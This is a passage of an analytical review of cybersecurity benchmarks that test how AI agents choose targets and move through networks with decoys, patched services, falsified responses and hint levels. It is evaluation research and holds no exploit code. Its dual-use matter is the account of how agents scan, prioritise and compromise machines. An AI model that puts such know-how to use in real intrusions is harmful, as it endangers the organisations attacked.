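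The remaining comparison is with the same agent on the same network, but told in advance which machines are useful. In the first example, the agent would succeed 80% of the time with that knowledge and 28% without it. Dividing 28 by 80 gives 0.35, the chance that the agent both finds the machine and chooses it. *Perry* includes a similar comparison between two scripted attackers on a 50-machine copy of the network from the Equifax breach. Decoys delayed one attacker by 49% but the other, which knew the layout in advance, by only 2.5%. The two scripts differed, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. On a second network, however, a defender slowed the informed attacker by 54.5% by leaking a false layout.

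As in single-target tests, an agent that is told which machines are useful doesn't have to decide when to give up on a machine. The gap between the two runs therefore includes the effect of giving up too early or too late. The hint should only name the machines, because describing their flaws would also make exploitation easier and overstate the difficulty that searching adds.

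## Ranges with decoys and many possible targets

Three public benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give an agent many possible targets at once. *PACEbench* mixes vulnerable web services with patched ones. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) runs 40 CTF challenges side by side on one machine. *AgentCyberRange* places its vulnerable machines among decoys. The benchmarks differ in how much of the choosing they leave to the agent, and their headline scores don't show that difference.

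### Vulnerable services next to patched ones

Liu, Huang and colleagues released *PACEbench* in October 2025 to move away from the assumption that a target is vulnerable. It has 32 tasks built around published flaws in real web software. Seventeen tasks contain one flaw on one host. Seven "blended" tasks run three to five services at once, each on its own port, and the agent isn't told how many are vulnerable. It has to decide where to look and, because it can end the run itself, when it has found everything. The other eight tasks test chained attacks and firewalls.

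The researchers tested seven models in a harness called PACEagent, which separates the work into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation. Each model had five attempts at each task and needed only one success to pass. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.412 on the single-host tasks and 0.263 on the blended ones. Those scores are consistent with success on 7 of the 17 flaws in the single-host tasks and 5 of the 19 in the blended tasks. Three other models scored above zero on both kinds of task, and all three did worse on the blended ones.

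Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the benign hosts, meaning the patched services, which in their view severely weaken the agents' reconnaissance and targeting. Peng and colleagues repeat this in their survey, which describes the blended tasks as networks "with benign interference". But most of the blended tasks contain no patched services, according to the task list in the appendix to *PACEbench*.

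| Blended tasks | Vulnerable services in each | Patched services in each | Flaws in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BK | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| BN_1 to BN_5 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

Only two of the seven tasks include patched services, and those two tasks contain 4 of the 19 flaws. In both tasks, the patched services are Gitea, which hosts code, and WordPress, which runs websites.

The paper's main example has the same problem. Several models could exploit a file-upload flaw when it was the only target, but none could exploit it in the task BN_4. According to the main text, BN_4 blends the vulnerable service with benign hosts, but the appendix lists the other two services as vulnerable too. The example therefore shows that agents can miss a flaw when there are three vulnerable services instead of one, but not whether they can recognise a secure service.

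This leaves the claim about benign hosts unproven, though not refuted. The five BN tasks reuse 15 of the 17 single flaws, once each. Claude exploited 7 of the 17 on single hosts, so it exploited between 5 and 7 of those 15. Its total for the blended tasks is compatible with two opposite explanations:

- If it missed all four flaws that sat beside patched services, it exploited 5 of the 15 in the BN tasks. That could match its single-host result exactly, in which case the patched services would account for the whole drop.
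- If it exploited all four, it managed only 1 of the 15 where every service was vulnerable, and the patched services would account for none of the drop.

The step budget is another possible cause of the drop. Agents had 80 steps for a single flaw and 150 for a blended task, or 50 per flaw when the task had three. An agent could run out of steps there even if it never chose badly. The drop could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 28% of the time if the two groups of flaws were equally hard.

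Even a proven effect would be weak evidence about larger networks. B1 has three services, so an agent that tried them in random order would try one wrong service on average before reaching the vulnerable one, and it is allowed 150 steps.

A comparison of harnesses also suggests that the blended tasks don't mainly test reconnaissance. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, an existing harness without the three separate phases. PACEagent scored 0.18 higher on single hosts and 0.20 higher on chained attacks, but only 0.05 higher on the blended tasks, or about one extra flaw. A harness with its own reconnaissance phase should have helped more if finding the right service were the main obstacle there, but a difference of about one flaw is too small to be conclusive.

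### Newer models on the same tasks

The 2025 scores are out of date. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran ten newer models on *PACEbench* for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They used the CAI harness, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the PACEagent scores. The counts below are inferred from the published decimals.

| Model | Single-host flaws exploited, of 17 | Blended-task flaws exploited, of 19 |
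|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | 6 | 5 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 6 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 1 | 0 |

All ten models exploited a smaller share of the flaws in the blended tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues again attribute this to hosts without flaws, although they describe the BN tasks as having no benign hosts.

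They also conclude that success on a single target poorly predicts success among several, and here their data support them. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on single hosts but exploited fewer than half as many flaws in the blended tasks. MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3-max tied on single hosts but scored 1 and 5 on the blended tasks. Ranking these models by their single-host results would therefore give the wrong order for the blended tasks, whatever caused the drop.

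### Forty services on one machine

*CTFExplorer*, first released as CyberExplorer, offers far more targets. Rani and colleagues took 40 web challenges from six sources, including nine from NYU CTF Bench, and ran them together on one virtual machine. Each challenge has its own port, and the agent starts without knowing what any of the challenges are. Rani and colleagues wanted to see which challenges agents would attempt, in what order, and when they would give up on one.

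Their harness makes most of these decisions itself. It works as follows:

1. A reconnaissance agent scans the machine and lists the open ports.
2. The harness puts every port it has found into a queue.
3. It takes the next few ports from the queue and assigns a separate team of agents to each. A team may work only on its own port.
4. Within a team, agents work one after another on small budgets. Each leaves notes for the next, and a supervising model turns the notes into a new task.
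5. The team stops when it finds the flag, reaches its limit of agents or money, or triggers a rule for dead ends. The rule applies if a set number of attempts has turned up nothing of at least medium severity.

A model in this harness can't skip a service that looks hopeless or leave one for a better target. It would gain little by doing so, because each service has its own budget and money one team wastes on an impossible challenge doesn't reduce another team's share. The model does influence when a team stops, since an agent can request up to four budget extensions and a model grades the severity of the team's findings.

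All 40 services are also vulnerable, so an agent can still assume that any service it targets is vulnerable. Some challenges are too hard for the agents, but none is a decoy.

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Services worked through, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 29 |
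| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

Rani and colleagues also report an "exploration efficiency", the number of targets solved divided by the number explored. They give Gemini 3 Pro 64.50%, but it solved 11 of the 40 targets it explored, which is 27.5%. Their figures for GPT-5.2, Qwen and the two Claude models all match the counts in the table, so the one for Gemini is probably a mistake. At 27.5%, Gemini would still be ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but by 5 percentage points instead of 42. They cite the higher figure as a sign that Gemini is unusually good at turning exploration into successful attacks, and the corrected figure gives little support for that.

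Their evidence of prioritisation is weak for a different reason. They charted each model's progress on each service over time and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro got much further on some services than on others, which they take as a sign that it set priorities. But the harness had already sent a team to every service, so the uneven progress more likely reflects which challenges DeepSeek could handle.

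The benchmark is more informative about when teams give up. In an appendix, Rani and colleagues varied how many agents a team could use, and reduced the money per agent as the number rose. When GPT-5.2 solved a service, it needed about 1.2 agents on average under every setting. On services it did not solve, it used an average of 3.9 agents when the limit was four, 4.3 when it was seven and 8.1 when it was ten. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern, using 3.8, 5.1 and 9.3 agents on the services it did not solve. In most of these settings, many teams seem to have stopped because they reached the limit, not because they judged the service hopeless.

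With a limit of ten, GPT-5.2 used 152 agents, and about 122 of them went to dead ends. Stopping every team after two or three agents would have avoided most of those 122 and probably lost few solutions. The harness would have to enforce such a rule, because the models didn't apply one themselves.

The appendix counts 55–62.5% of the services as solved by GPT-5.2, but the main results list correct flags for only 7 of 40 (17.5%). The appendix presumably uses a looser definition of "solved". The gap in effort between solved services and dead ends is so wide that it would probably remain under a different definition, but the exact averages may change.

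A separate case study comes closer to testing discovery inside a network. In each of its two challenges, a public website leads to a hidden internal service, and the challenges contain five flags in total. Every model got into at least one of the systems, but none recovered more than two flags. The models could exploit a service that a port scan had revealed, but they mostly failed to find or use the internal service behind it.

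### Eight networks and 113 decoys

*AgentCyberRange*, from June 2026, leaves more choices to the agent than the other two benchmarks do. Six security specialists built its eight networks. Most of the machines are decoys, and an agent has to take over certain connecting machines before it can scan the next subnet.

Liu, Dai and colleagues added several obstacles found in real companies. Some machines restart periodically, which cuts off an agent that hasn't kept a way back in. Others run antivirus software. In some ranges, a second AI agent plays the defender and reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. The attacking agent proves that it controls a machine by writing a marker file there, which a separate program checks for. Each run ends after 500 steps or two hours.

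The table shows how six agents did when they knew only the entry addresses.

| Model | Average over three runs | Taken in at least one of three runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 minutes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 minutes |
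| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 minutes |

GPT-5.5's 31.7% fits 13 out of 41, so the benchmark apparently scores 41 markers on the attack routes and excludes the decoys. An agent that tries and fails to take a decoy therefore loses time but no points. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes 12 runs in which the model refused to continue on safety grounds. When the prompt also listed the weak points, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3%.

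The agents' results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.5 took about 13 of the 41 machines in an average run, but 18 different machines across its three runs. In some ranges the best agents took nearly the whole network, and in others they never got past the entry point.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and no one appears to have published results on these ranges for a later model. The scores probably understate what current agents can do.

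Liu, Dai and colleagues also tested the same agents on 110 flaws in 15 web applications, where GPT-5.5 again came first with an average of 16.1%. It was the only agent that visibly used tools for discovering hidden pages, while most others relied on sending individual requests by hand. Better searching may explain part of its lead, since agents mostly missed the flaws deep inside a site.

### Where the steps went

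Liu, Dai and colleagues say agents wasted "many steps" on machines with no exploitable weakness but give no number, so an evaluator can't compare the agents' choices with a random order. At 30 steps per dead end, an agent that tried machines in random order would waste about 400 of the 500 steps on the first network. "Many steps" could mean 200, which would be better than random, or 450, which would be worse.

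Reconnaissance and exploitation made up the largest shares of every agent's actions, but exploitation includes attacks on both decoys and useful machines, so the breakdown doesn't show how often agents attacked each.

Time may also have mattered more than steps for some agents. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 of the 120 minutes available, so many of its runs probably ended because time ran out. Counting steps understates how much a dead end sets back a slow model.

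The agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Again there are no counts. An agent can trigger a honeypot in at least two ways. It may judge the machine promising and attack it, which is a failure of prioritisation, or it may scan a whole subnet and contact every machine there, honeypots included, before choosing a target.

The prompt encourages the second kind of behaviour, with instructions to "iterate aggressively" and keep moving but none to stay unnoticed. Setting off an alarm doesn't lower the score unless a defender reacts. The result is good evidence that these agents are noisy by default, but an agent told to avoid detection might behave differently.

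Agents also often failed to follow up on what a captured machine contained, as on the route through the company wiki. Liu, Dai and colleagues gave the cases that no agent had solved to PentestGPT-V2, the difficulty-estimating agent by Deng and colleagues. It did basic reconnaissance and tested for flaws, but it also failed to search systematically for passwords that would have opened the next machine, and estimating difficulty doesn't help much with a route that the agent hasn't noticed.

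### One run, machine by machine

Liu, Dai and colleagues describe one of GPT-5.5's runs on the first network in enough detail to follow its choices.

GPT-5.5 began by identifying the services it could reach from outside. It dropped several as unproductive, including a data cache that turned out to be empty. It then correctly settled on a reporting application and took full control of the machine running it.

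Before scanning for its next target, the agent searched the database on the first machine it had captured and found an administrator's password for a content-management system in the second segment of the network. It connected through the first machine, logged in and took over the second machine. From there it scanned the third segment, found another vulnerable service and compromised that too.

The run stalled at the message-queue service that GPT-5.5 exploited in another attempt. The intended route required a password from the machine the agent had just compromised, and the agent didn't find it.

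Up to that point, the agent had dismissed poor targets for a good reason and used a password it had found to decide where to go next. According to the failure analysis, most runs lack this kind of prioritising. The run shows that GPT-5.5 can prioritise, though not how often it does. Liu, Dai and colleagues picked it to illustrate a complex attack, so it is probably better than average. An empty cache is also an easy decoy to dismiss, and the prompt had warned the agent that some entry points might be decoys.

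### Vulnerable machines and valuable machines

The decoys in *AgentCyberRange* are bad targets because they lead nowhere. Since every captured machine on a route counts the same, the benchmark tests whether an agent can find a way through a network, but not whether it can tell which machines are worth capturing. The other two benchmarks have the same limitation because all their flags count equally.

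An evaluator could test that judgement by adding vulnerable but worthless machines and giving the agent a goal that only some machines serve, so that breaking into the wrong machine counts as a mistake. This would still test only host prioritisation. None of the three benchmarks tests target selection, because each gives the agent a system that someone else has chosen.

### When the target gives false evidence

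Besides misleading an agent with decoys that look useful, a defender can make a vulnerable system look secure. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that people use for practice. A program placed between the agent and the shop could alter the shop's responses before the agent saw them, but the shop itself stayed vulnerable throughout.

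They ran 450 tests using five models, including GPT-5.5. The tests came in matched pairs, one with honest responses and one with falsified ones, and each test concerned one of three flaws. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported it, and the record of its actions supported the report.

| Flaw | What the agent saw in the falsified runs | Success with honest responses | Success with falsified responses |
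|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the login and search forms | Every attack of a recognised form appeared to fail | 44.0% | 0% |
| Login token that exposes password data | The first token had the data removed | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two attempts appeared to return the agent's own empty basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |

For the token and the basket, the agent could get genuine evidence by trying again, and many runs recovered. On the token, GPT-5.5 was the most affected model, and its success rate fell from 73% to 20%. For SQL injection, repeating the attack never helped. The agent had to send it in a form that the falsifying program didn't recognise, and no run of any model got proof that way.

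In the SQL injection tests, false responses led the agents to take a median of 14 additional actions, within a limit of 40 tool calls, and 9 of the 14 repeated something the agent had already tried. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent switched to a different kind of attack, a different page or an independent check, but still found no proof. Chen and colleagues doubled the time limit in a smaller set of runs and got much the same result.

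Some of this behaviour was reasonable, since an agent that sees every attack fail has good reason to conclude that the flaw isn't there. The route that remained open was narrow, and Chen and colleagues knew about it only because they had designed the test. The repeats are a clearer weakness, because the agent learned little from each one.

On a network, a defender who used this trick could make an attacker waste steps on a vulnerable machine and still fail to break in. *ATOBench* can't show whether agents would waste those steps. Its agents had only one target, and the prompt named the area to test, so they had little reason to stop. To find out, an evaluator would have to falsify the responses of one machine on a network where the agent could still break into others.

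## Experiments that vary what the agent is told

An evaluator can measure how much the need to search holds an agent back by running the same task several times and giving the agent more information each time. The targets, tools and budget stay the same, so any rise in the success rate estimates how much the extra information helped.

*CyberGym* (2025) uses this design in tasks where the agent has to write an input that triggers a flaw in a single program. At the lowest of four information levels, the agent gets only the program's source code. The second level adds a description of the flaw, the third adds details of the crash, and the fourth adds the code that fixes the flaw. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) points out that these last two additions leak parts of the solution.

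In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu and colleagues adapted the design to web applications and networks. Each has three hint levels, and each level adds to the one before.

| Hint level | Web application | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The site's address | The addresses of the entry points |
| 1 | The vulnerable pages | A map of the subnets and the machines that connect them |
| 2 | The type of flaw on each page | Specific weaknesses and the machines that have them |

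The next table gives each agent's success rate at levels 0, 1 and 2, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
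| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

### Naming the vulnerable pages

GPT-5.5's success rate on the web tasks doubled when the prompt named the vulnerable pages, and the other five agents also improved. Liu and colleagues report a largest gain of 21.81 percentage points, but the largest in their detailed results is 16.1 points on this measure, or 19.1 points if a flaw counts as found when any of the three runs finds it. With any of these figures, finding the page is a large part of the difficulty.

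In the simple model of search, dividing 16.1 by 32.1 gives 0.5. This means that GPT-5.5, without help, had about an even chance of finding the page and choosing to work on it, for the flaws it could exploit.

GPT-5.5 still missed two thirds of the flaws when it was told which pages they were on. Liu and colleagues call too little exploration the primary cause of failure, but naming the pages removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures. Too little exploration may still explain some of the remaining failures, because some pages work only after the agent has logged in or placed an order, and the agent must still find which input on the page is vulnerable.

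Adding the type of flaw to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's score by less than one point, and Qwen and Kimi did slightly worse with it. One likely reason is that the prompt at every level already lists the types of flaw that count and what the agent must do to prove each, so knowing the type of a particular flaw only narrows that list.

Part of the gain from naming the pages may come from the scoring. The benchmark gives credit only for flaws on its own list, but agents also found real flaws outside it, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a widely used tool for generating content with AI. Naming the pages tells an agent which ones the evaluator will check. An agent that has only the site's address can spend many of its 150 steps on a real flaw and get no credit for it.

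### Why a map is not a choice

A network map made almost no difference to five of the six agents. Judging by the percentages, the total number of machines each one took across three runs changed by at most two, out of a possible 123. GPT-5.5, for example, took 40 with the map and 39 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with the map, but Liu and colleagues left out the runs it refused to finish, so its scores with and without the map may not cover the same networks.

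The map saves the agent little work, because scanning software can check all 256 addresses in a subnet with one command. An agent that can reach a subnet can soon list the machines there without a map. With or without the map, it still has to decide which of them to attack. In the range where 15 of the 18 machines are decoys, an agent with the map can still choose any of the 15.

The map marks the machines that connect one subnet to another, but not which machines the agent can break into. In Liu and colleagues' example prompt, the map shows one of the two entry points as a bridge into the second subnet, while the list of weaknesses places the vulnerable application on the other entry point. An agent that used the map to set priorities could easily start with the wrong machine.

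At level 2, the agent gets a list of weaknesses, so it doesn't have to choose its own targets. Every agent did better with this list than with the map alone, and GPT-5.5 gained 14 points. But the list also describes the weaknesses and may include the locations of leaked passwords, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to better target choice. *AgentCyberRange* has no level that only names the useful machines.

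### Withholding the choice itself

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating information from choice, though the choice was among attacks rather than machines. Its pipeline lists possible weaknesses, removes those that don't apply, decides which to attack next, and then writes the attack. The pipeline, using GPT-4o, was run three times on each of 12 scenarios. The researchers also replaced its output at one stage after another with answers from human experts. The number of successful runs is inferred from the percentages.

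| Expert answers supplied | Success rate | Successful runs, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 11 |
| The list of weaknesses | 50% | 18 |
| The list, with irrelevant entries removed | 53% | 19 |
| The filtered list, and which weakness to attack next | 67% | 24 |

With the complete list, the pipeline succeeded in seven more runs. Once it had a clean list, telling it what to attack next added another five. This is good evidence that choosing a target is a separate difficulty, because the pipeline already had the information it needed and still chose badly.

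The experts' choices also came with a stated aim for each step, such as logging in as an administrator, which may account for some of the gain. When Yang and colleagues graded the choice of weakness separately, the models averaged 0.25, about the same as ranking the weaknesses by their standard severity. When the prompt stated the step's aim, the average rose to 0.50.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the pipeline had no fallback when a stage went wrong. A current agent can detect that an attack is failing and try another, so a bad first choice probably matters less.

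In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research, part of a cloud-security company, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, varied whether the prompt told agents which website to attack. They built ten vulnerable sites modelled on real incidents and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack them. The models solved nine of the ten challenges when the prompt named one site at a time. They solved fewer when it gave only the domain that hosted all ten, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

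According to Wiz Research and Irregular, the agents jumped between subdomains and tested superficial issues instead of following promising leads. A human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. The flaws were the same in both tests, so the extra cost is a much more direct measure of the wider search's effect than the gain from the list of weaknesses in *AgentCyberRange*.

Each success still cost only $1 to $10, which would deter few attackers. But the agents were searching a domain full of sites built to be vulnerable. The same behavior would probably cost more per success on a real company's domain, where most sites may be secure.

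### Giving agents the right diagnosis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tried to measure how well agents exploit flaws when poor reconnaissance doesn't limit them. They built 70 vulnerable web targets and tested five open-source agent frameworks on 50 of them. They also tested two of the frameworks on all 70.

Each test had two phases. In the first, the agent investigated the target and had to name the CVE number of the target's flaw. If it failed, the evaluators put the correct number into its prompt before the second phase, in which it tried to break in.

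Experiments use this design because an agent that misreads scan output may settle on the wrong flaw and never try an attack it could have carried out. Yu and colleagues found 51 cases in which an agent without extra reference material failed to identify the flaw but broke in once it was given the flaw's number. They attribute the failed identifications mainly to agents' difficulty in picking out relevant details from long, unstructured scan results.

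They conclude that agents can exploit up to 90% of targets when they have accurate information, but identify only about 50% of the flaws by themselves. However, the agent that reached 90% also had a knowledge base with templates of working attacks, which the agents that identified about half of the flaws did not have. The table compares the five frameworks under the same conditions, on the 50 targets that all of them attempted with Gemini 3 Pro. The "exploited" columns include targets where the evaluators supplied the CVE number.

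| Framework | Identified, no knowledge base | Exploited, no knowledge base | Identified, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the knowledge base, only Hexstrike-AI exploited many more flaws than it identified. With it, four of the five frameworks identified more flaws than they exploited. Reconnaissance therefore doesn't look weaker than exploitation in general, and the knowledge base made a large difference to both.

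Yu and colleagues don't report how often agents would have succeeded without being given the correct CVE numbers, but the rate can be estimated from their figures. Agents succeeded in 142 (57%) of the 250 runs in which the five frameworks had no knowledge base. If all 51 rescued cases come from those runs, agents would have succeeded in only 91 (36%) without the correct CVE numbers.

On the same assumption, agents exploited 68% of the flaws they identified themselves, but only 44% of those the evaluators had to name. Targets that are hard to diagnose also seem hard to exploit. Multiplying the overall rates for the two steps would give 30%, below the estimated 36%. Even 36% may be too low, because an agent can sometimes break in without knowing the flaw's catalogue number.

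None of these tests involved choosing a host, since the agent always knew which target to attack. The injected hint also revealed a lot, because the agent may recall a published attack from its CVE number. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests supply only the vulnerable page, the input and the category of flaw. Such a hint would be close to the most detailed web hint in *AgentCyberRange*.

### What else can change the score

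Agents' results vary from run to run, so a small difference between hint levels may be due to chance. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5's first run on the networks scored 31.7% without the map and 39.0% with it, but over three runs the gain shrank to one point. On the web tasks, Qwen's first-run score fell from 26.4% to 12.7% when the prompt added the types of flaw, although its average barely changed. An evaluator who ran each level once could have concluded that the map helps and that naming flaw types hurts. The gain from naming the vulnerable pages is more convincing, because it was large for GPT-5.5 and appeared for all six agents.

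A hint can also reveal to the agent that success is possible. When a prompt identifies a page as vulnerable, the agent can again assume that there is a flaw to find.

Agents sometimes give up because they doubt that an attack can work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a description of a real flaw and an input that triggers it, and asked them to turn the flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution, so stopping may sometimes have been right. But telling both models that a solution existed might have raised their scores, even with no other information about the target.

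In a related study of code review, *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe, changing only the text around the code. When that text included an earlier verdict of "vulnerable", most models became more likely to agree. False alarms rose about as much as correct detections, and the models often couldn't identify the actual flaw. In *AgentCyberRange*, a false alarm scores nothing because the agent has to show a working attack. Believing that a page is vulnerable could still raise an agent's score by making it more persistent.

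An evaluator could tell the agent that a site contains flaws without saying where they are. If that alone raised the success rate, part of the gain from naming the pages would come from the assurance that flaws exist. The evaluator could also name some secure pages along with the vulnerable ones, so that the agent still has to judge which ones to spend time on.

An agent that succeeds after a hint may not have used the hint. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 came from a flaw other than the one it was supposed to exploit. Usually agents came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. In a few cases they decided the original was hopeless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues count only attacks that use the intended flaw, which makes comparisons between agents cleaner but leaves out some of the searching that agents do unprompted.

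A hint may make an agent search less widely. While investigating a real break-in at a customer, Wiz Research and Irregular told an agent about three directories that an initial scan had found on a server. The agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour, stayed within those directories and found nothing. A human investigator ran a broader scan and found an exposed management page in about five minutes. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that partial findings can lead an agent to search only the area those findings cover. They describe no run without this hint, so the agent might have failed anyway.

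## Whole-network ranges with a fixed objective

Some evaluators give an agent access to a network it has never seen and a valuable target to reach there, such as a database or an administrator's password. The agent has to map the network, decide where to go next and move from machine to machine. The evaluator has already picked the organisation, provided the first access and decided what is worth taking.

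Scores on these ranges rose quickly in 2026. In April, one model became the first to finish AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. By December, two other models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. How much of this rise reflects better discovery depends on how evaluators built the ranges and what they told the agents.

### A model that plans and software that scans

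*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. (The survey by Peng and colleagues lists only ten.) The networks are based on public reports of real attacks, reference designs and earlier research. One imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, in which attackers broke into two web servers, found plaintext passwords on one of them, and used these to take data from 48 databases.

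An attack on MHBench succeeds if the agent obtains at least one critical asset, meaning a key host or important data. Singer and colleagues first tried existing systems on ten of the 40 networks. Only ExpertPromptShell got any data out. It gives the model a command line and a prompt that they wrote with an expert at a leading AI developer. ExpertPromptShell running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks.

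Singer and colleagues' own system, Incalmo, succeeded in 37 with the same model. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

Incalmo handles most of the detailed work for the model. The model chooses the next task in general terms, such as reconnaissance or infecting a server, and a specialised "task agent" carries it out using established methods. Separate services keep track of the environment, maintain a graph of possible attacks and control the captured machines. During reconnaissance, the model therefore doesn't have to write the scanning commands or keep all the results in its own context.

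The gap between 3 and 37 therefore shows that Sonnet 4 could direct an attack once other software did the scanning, the break-ins and the record-keeping. It doesn't measure how well Sonnet 4 discovers a network. The gap also can't be attributed entirely to reconnaissance, because Incalmo helped with everything else too. To isolate the effect of reconnaissance, an evaluator could make the model do its own scanning but leave the other task agents in place.

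Singer and colleagues compared the failed runs with reference solutions and found that ExpertPromptShell had completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. They describe agents that pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, lost control of captured machines and filled their context with clutter. Only the first of these problems looks like a failure to prioritise.

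It is also unclear how much of the prioritising Incalmo left to the model. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo. Either choosing the next task is easy in those networks, or the graph of possible attacks largely determines the choice. But ready-made actions alone don't seem to be enough. Caldera, a MITRE tool that works without a language model, has more than 1,000 of them and still made little progress on the ten networks.

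The Equifax design may make the choice of target especially easy. A network with the same proportions as the real breach would have 48 databases among 50 machines, and data from any one of them would count as a success. In the simple model of search, an agent on this network wastes almost no effort on dead ends, and its main problem is getting the passwords.

Newer models need less help. Anthropic reports that in two of five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in a simulation of the Equifax breach using only a command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security-testing tools. The model had no custom toolkit and had to do its own reconnaissance, so this is better evidence of discovery than Incalmo's 37 successes.

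The Equifax breach is a poor choice for testing discovery. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the published flaw immediately and wrote an attack without looking it up. Because so much has been written about the breach, the model may also have remembered that passwords on the web servers led to the databases. Using an invented company would rule out that possibility.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began building its own networks partly because CTF tasks involve so little searching. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the machines in these tasks can usually all reach each other, so a quick port scan reveals the layout, and that real red herrings are rare. Ghanem wanted ranges where an agent would have to explore, backtrack and connect information from different places, such as a document on one machine that might reveal how another part of the network was built.

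Ghanem also thought tedious reconnaissance was especially worth measuring. Competition designers leave it out because people find it boring, but it may be where models and human attackers differ most. AISI's ranges at the time still assumed the attacker already had access, because there are many ways to gain it.

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

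OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs, according to gentic.news. A later report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

The original Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, since its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps implied by its overall average. The failed runs had usually got well past the initial reconnaissance. But an agent has to discover new machines throughout the attack, so poor discovery could still have stopped them later.

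A long chain also magnifies small weaknesses. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96% at each step. An agent that failed one step in 25 would fail most of its runs, and it would get the same score whether it had overlooked something or botched an attack.

Cooling Tower is a second AISI range, built around operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete it, but AISI cautions that this is weak evidence of how well the model can attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer version finished 3 of 10 runs.

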